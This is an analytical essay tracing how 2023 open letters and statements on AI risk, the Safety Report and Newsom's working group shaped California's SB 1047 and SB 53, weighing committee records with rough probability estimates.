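The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), written for a hearing on 18 June 2024, opens with three paragraphs from "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Current and former employees of AI companies, mostly OpenAI, had published this open letter two weeks earlier, with endorsements from Hinton, Bengio and Russell. The employees warned that loss of control over AI could end in human extinction, and that their companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight.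 They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns, and argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them weren't yet illegal.

Later in the analysis, the staff quoted a long extract from the pause letter, including its demand for a moratorium, and the full extinction statement, naming Hinton, Bengio and several company heads as signatories. They used both to argue that regulation was urgent. It is hard to find a legislative document that gives the 2023 statements more space.

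Even so, this is fairly weak evidence that the statements produced the bill. The staff introduced the passage as the Senate Judiciary Committee's account, so they seem to have copied it from that committee's earlier analysis. If they did, the two committees' citations count as roughly one piece of evidence. In his own statement in the June analysis, Wiener mentioned no scientists and wrote instead about the hard lessons of letting earlier technology grow unchecked. The employees' letter can't have inspired the bill, which the Senate had passed before the letter came out.

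By the next summer the staff were relying on a different source. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an earlier analysis of the second bill dated 16 July, begins with Bengio's International AI Safety Report and its "evidence dilemma", the problem of having to act before the evidence is complete. The staff wrote that Newsom had emphasised this dilemma in his veto. But the Safety Report came out four months after the veto, and the part of his message they quoted doesn't use the term. Applying Bengio's concept to the governor's earlier decision may be a small case of conceptual use, but it also suited a committee that wanted to present the new bill as an answer to his objections.

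In their September analysis, the committee's staff mentioned the extinction statement in one sentence, on page 14 of 29, in a discussion of loss of control. They left out the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, named no signatories and put the source in a footnote. They cited the Safety Report in at least eight footnotes and quoted the working group's report at length. They mostly used the Safety Report to explain why frontier AI might be dangerous, and the working group's report to explain what the bill would do about it. They no longer mentioned the pause letter or the employees' letter.

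The law is available as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. In its findings, the legislature named the working group twice and mentioned testimony from its own hearings without saying who testified. It did not name any scientists' statement or even the Safety Report. The statements therefore appear only in the staff's briefings, where they took up less space in the second year than in the first.

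### What the working group added

The statements could still have influenced the law through the working group, but its report (Bommasani et al.) contains little sign of this. The report cites neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement. It cites the *Science* paper once, for the general point that governing AI requires understanding context. Distel and colleagues, who studied references in medical guidelines, would probably call that a token citation.

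They relied much more heavily on the Safety Report. They wrote that they "build directly upon" it, and took from it their summary of what AI can do, their categories of risk and the evidence dilemma. They then used the dilemma to argue for their main proposals, which were public disclosure, access for outside researchers and incident reports. Their reasoning was that governments that must decide with incomplete evidence can at least make companies produce more of it.

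The group would probably have proposed these things without Bengio's Safety Report, though the report gave them a good argument. Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang had already helped create an index that scores AI developers on transparency. In 2024 developers scored an average of 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing their models' effects on society. Some of the group's authors had also helped write a federal advisory committee's 2023 recommendation on incident reporting, before any version of the Safety Report existed.

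The personal links are stronger than the citations. Bommasani, Liang, Dawn Song and Deborah Raji had worked on the Safety Report, and Song also co-wrote the *Science* paper. Bengio reviewed the working group's draft, but so did Arvind Narayanan, who had questioned whether extinction should be an urgent priority. The list of reviewers is therefore weak evidence of which views prevailed.

Between March and June the group added several paragraphs on new evidence of danger, much of it from the companies' own tests. In April, for example, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. A scientist may have pointed the group to these results, but the group left commenters' names out of its published summary of more than 60 comments. Bengio's comments on the draft would show whether the group made any changes he asked for.

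A citation by the working group didn't guarantee that a proposal would become law. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates asked in a less famous open letter for a "safe harbor", meaning legal protection for independent researchers who test AI models for dangers. Bommasani and Liang had co-written a paper proposing the same thing. The working group cited the letter and argued for the protection at some length, but SB 53 doesn't provide it. The September amendments even removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, so outside testers and auditors weren't covered.

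We can make a rough estimate of the chance that the 2023 statements affected the law through the Safety Report. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the statements made a real difference to the report. If they did, there is a 40% chance that this changed what the working group recommended, and if it did, a 95% chance that the changed recommendation affected the law. The chance that all three happened is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 11%. The result is low because the first two steps are each less likely than not, even though the last is very likely.

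### The group behind both the statement and the bill

In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that promotes it and often helps to draft it. According to the committee's 2024 analysis, SB 1047's three sponsors were Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The last is the advocacy arm of the group that released the extinction statement, and it was helping to promote a bill about the same danger less than nine months after the statement.

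This is a clear example of a common cause. The Action Fund could have approached Wiener even if the Center had never published the statement.

The statement could also have had influence through the sponsor, since an organisation that had just recruited such famous signatories might find it easier to get a meeting with a senator. To tell these possibilities apart, we would need to know when Wiener first spoke to the sponsors, who contacted whom, and whether anyone brought up the statement. The extract from the Action Fund's letter that the staff printed discusses citizens' safety and national security and does not mention the statement.

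SB 53, a law on catastrophic AI risk, passed without the Action Fund, the Center's advocacy arm, in a formal role. The Action Fund was neither a sponsor nor on the list of registered supporters, although the first bill's other two sponsors remained and a group called Secure AI Project joined them. But SB 53 inherited much of its text and many of its supporters from the first bill, so its passage doesn't show what would have happened if the Action Fund had never been involved. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, did register its support for SB 53.

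### What survived the veto

The table compares the two bills. The details of SB 1047 come mainly from the September 2025 analysis, and its deadline for incident reports comes from the June 2024 version.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 as signed | Who wanted it or opposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | The *Science* paper's authors wanted governments to be able to halt dangerous development |
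| Ability to shut a model down | Required | No | Trade associations objected |
| Independent audits | Required | No, but large developers must describe how they use outside assessors | The *Science* paper's authors and the working group wanted outside checks, and opponents of SB 53 objected |
| State board for frontier models | Yes | No | The pause letter's signatories wanted new regulators |
| Checks on customers of large computing clusters | Yes | No | The pause letter's signatories wanted tracking of computing power |
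| Safety plan | Yes | Yes, and large developers must publish it | Many companies already had one, and the working group wanted more disclosure |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | The *Science* paper's authors and the working group |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, for employees who handle safety risks | The *Science* paper's authors, the employees' letter and the working group |
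| Public computing cluster | Yes | A plan for one | Wiener, since the working group treated it as outside its scope |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model | $1 million | Opponents wanted lower penalties |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. The 2025 bill omitted the ban, the shutdown requirement and the new regulator, and most of the duties it kept require companies to disclose information. These changes fit both the working group's emphasis on transparency and what industry wanted.

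The audits help separate these two explanations. In July the committee added yearly outside audits from 2030, and the staff explained this followed the working group's advice. By September the audits had been removed, and the staff listed this among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". On this point, industry's wishes prevailed over the working group's advice.

Legislators also ignored the working group's advice not to use company size to decide which developers to cover. In July they limited the bill to developers with revenues above $100 million, and by September they had raised the threshold to $500 million. Trade associations quoted the group's warning to the committee, arguing that small companies can build dangerous models too. Both the bill's authors and its critics cited the working group when it supported their position.

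In some places the staff gave the group too much credit. They presented the bill's definition of catastrophic risk as a response to the group's advice to focus on dangers that earlier technology did not pose. But Wiener had chosen most of the dangers in that definition before the working group existed. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 already covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed by an AI model acting on its own. An investigator who accepted the staff's explanation would mistake symbolic use for influence.

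SB 53 matches an open letter most closely on whistleblower protection. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 protected employees who reported that a developer was breaking the bill's rules. SB 53 also protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no rule, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Both ideas were in the employees' letter. The working group named the letter and made a similar argument about acts that are dangerous but legal, though it credited that argument to a 2025 article. Trade associations opposed this broader protection, arguing that tying protection to illegal acts keeps the law clear.

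Industry's influence is much easier to trace. In 2024 the staff quoted a complaint from the California Chamber of Commerce that developers would have to certify a model's safety before training it, then explained that the committee was removing that provision. They did the same with a complaint about the shutdown requirement. They did not link any amendment to a scientists' statement in this way in any of the three analyses. Because the staff tended to record such links, their absence is some evidence that scientists' statements did not prompt the amendments.

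### Scoring the evidence

The ratios in the next table are rough judgements, and each applies to the claim in the second column.

| Evidence | Claim | Type of test | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff quoted the pause letter and the extinction statement in 2024 | California wouldn't have considered SB 1047 in 2024 without the 2023 statements | Straw in the wind | 1.5 |
| The legislature had endorsed principles on existential AI risk in 2018 | The same | Straw in the wind | 0.7 |
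| The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm co-sponsored SB 1047 | The extinction statement itself led to the bill | Straw in the wind | About 1 |
| The findings repeat the working group's principles almost word for word | The working group shaped the wording of SB 53 | Smoking gun | Over 100 |
| Staff linked no amendment to a scientists' statement | The 2023 statements shaped the wording | Weak hoop test, failed | 0.5 |
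| SB 53 protects reports of dangerous but legal acts | The employees' letter shaped the wording | Stronger than a straw in the wind | 3 |
| Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite Hinton's and Bengio's support | Eminent scientists' support is enough to get a frontier AI bill signed | Hoop test, failed | Close to 0 |
| Staff recorded cuts made to satisfy opponents | Opponents made SB 53 less strict | Smoking gun | 20 |

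The fourth row is the strongest evidence. The working group had written that whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public-facing information sharing were "key instruments to increase transparency". The legislature's finding repeats this but omits third-party evaluations, which fits the removal of the audits. Four other findings closely follow the group's principles. Another lists hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in almost the same words the group had used to summarise the Safety Report. That list is probably the Safety Report's clearest trace in the law, although the legislature didn't cite the report.

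### Agenda

The 2023 statements probably helped put catastrophic AI risk on California's agenda, but they are less likely to have been necessary. In 2018, five years before the pause letter, the legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles, which came from a 2017 Future of Life Institute conference and describe AI's risks as potentially catastrophic or existential. But endorsing principles is easy, and no bill like SB 1047 followed until 2024. ChatGPT and GPT-4 are at least as likely as the statements to have prompted the move from endorsing principles to proposing a bill.

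If we start with a 25% probability that California wouldn't have considered SB 1047 in 2024 without the statements, the first two rows of the table raise it only to about 26%. Wiener's calendar and emails from 2023 would be far more useful than another citation. If he was already planning a bill in March 2023, the probability would drop to almost zero. If an aide remembered him asking for a bill after reading about the extinction statement, and a dated email confirmed it, the probability would rise well above half.

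### Wording

The working group shaped the law's findings and some of its duties. There is little evidence that the four consensus statements shaped either. The estimate of about 11% for the route through the Safety Report is probably close to the total for all routes, since the records don't show a more direct one.

The evidence that the employees' letter had an effect is stronger. If we start at 25% again, a ratio of 3 raises the probability that it shaped the whistleblower section to 50%. The first thing to check is the final August 2024 text of SB 1047. If that text already extended whistleblower protection to cover dangerous but legal acts, legislators added this within weeks of the letter and before the working group existed, which would make the letter a much more likely source. An interview with John Bennett, who prepared the September 2025 analysis, might also show where the wording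 came from.

### Adoption

Support from eminent scientists was not enough to get SB 1047 signed. Newsom probably signed SB 53 in 2025 because it required much less and had the backing of experts he had chosen. Anthropic also supported it. Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 covered only the largest models doesn't explain the different result, because SB 53 also applies only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and its strictest duties apply only to rich companies.

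In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the governor's office credited the working group's report and noted that the federal government had failed to act. Wiener thanked Newsom for convening the group and helping to refine the bill. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes wrote that the law moved California towards the principles in their report. None of them mentioned a scientists' statement.

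The group recommended more outside scrutiny than the final law requires, so it didn't simply approve what Newsom was prepared to sign, though one could suspect that he appointed a critic of SB 1047 to get the advice he wanted. The group may still have given him a respectable reason to sign a bill that resembled one he had vetoed.

The statements may also have contributed to SB 53 indirectly, through SB 1047. Without SB 1047 there would have been no veto and probably no working group. If there is a 26% chance that SB 1047 depended on the statements, and a 70% chance that SB 53 depended on SB 1047, there is about an 18% chance that California would not have had SB 53 in 2025 without the statements. The best evidence would be notes from the governor's office on both bills, especially any record of whether he would have signed something like SB 53 in 2024.

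### Strictness

These records contain no evidence that the statements made SB 53 stricter. The signatories who wanted new regulators, outside audits and the power to stop dangerous projects got none of these, and the staff attributed many of the final cuts to the bill's opponents. New York's RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it that June, allowed fines for a first violation ten times as high as SB 53's. A fair estimate is that there is perhaps a one in ten chance that California's law would have been weaker without the statements.

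The statements could have made the law weaker. The Assembly staff had presented SB 1047 as protection against human extinction, which may have drawn more opposition than a modest disclosure bill would have. It is equally possible that scientists' warnings stopped legislators from cutting SB 53 further. The emails between Wiener, the governor's office and the companies in the weeks before the 5 September amendments would help settle this. If they showed that someone had tried to remove incident reporting and that Wiener had kept it by citing Bengio's Safety Report, the report would deserve credit for one of the law's main duties. If instead every side had accepted incident reporting from the start, the estimate of one in ten would be too high.
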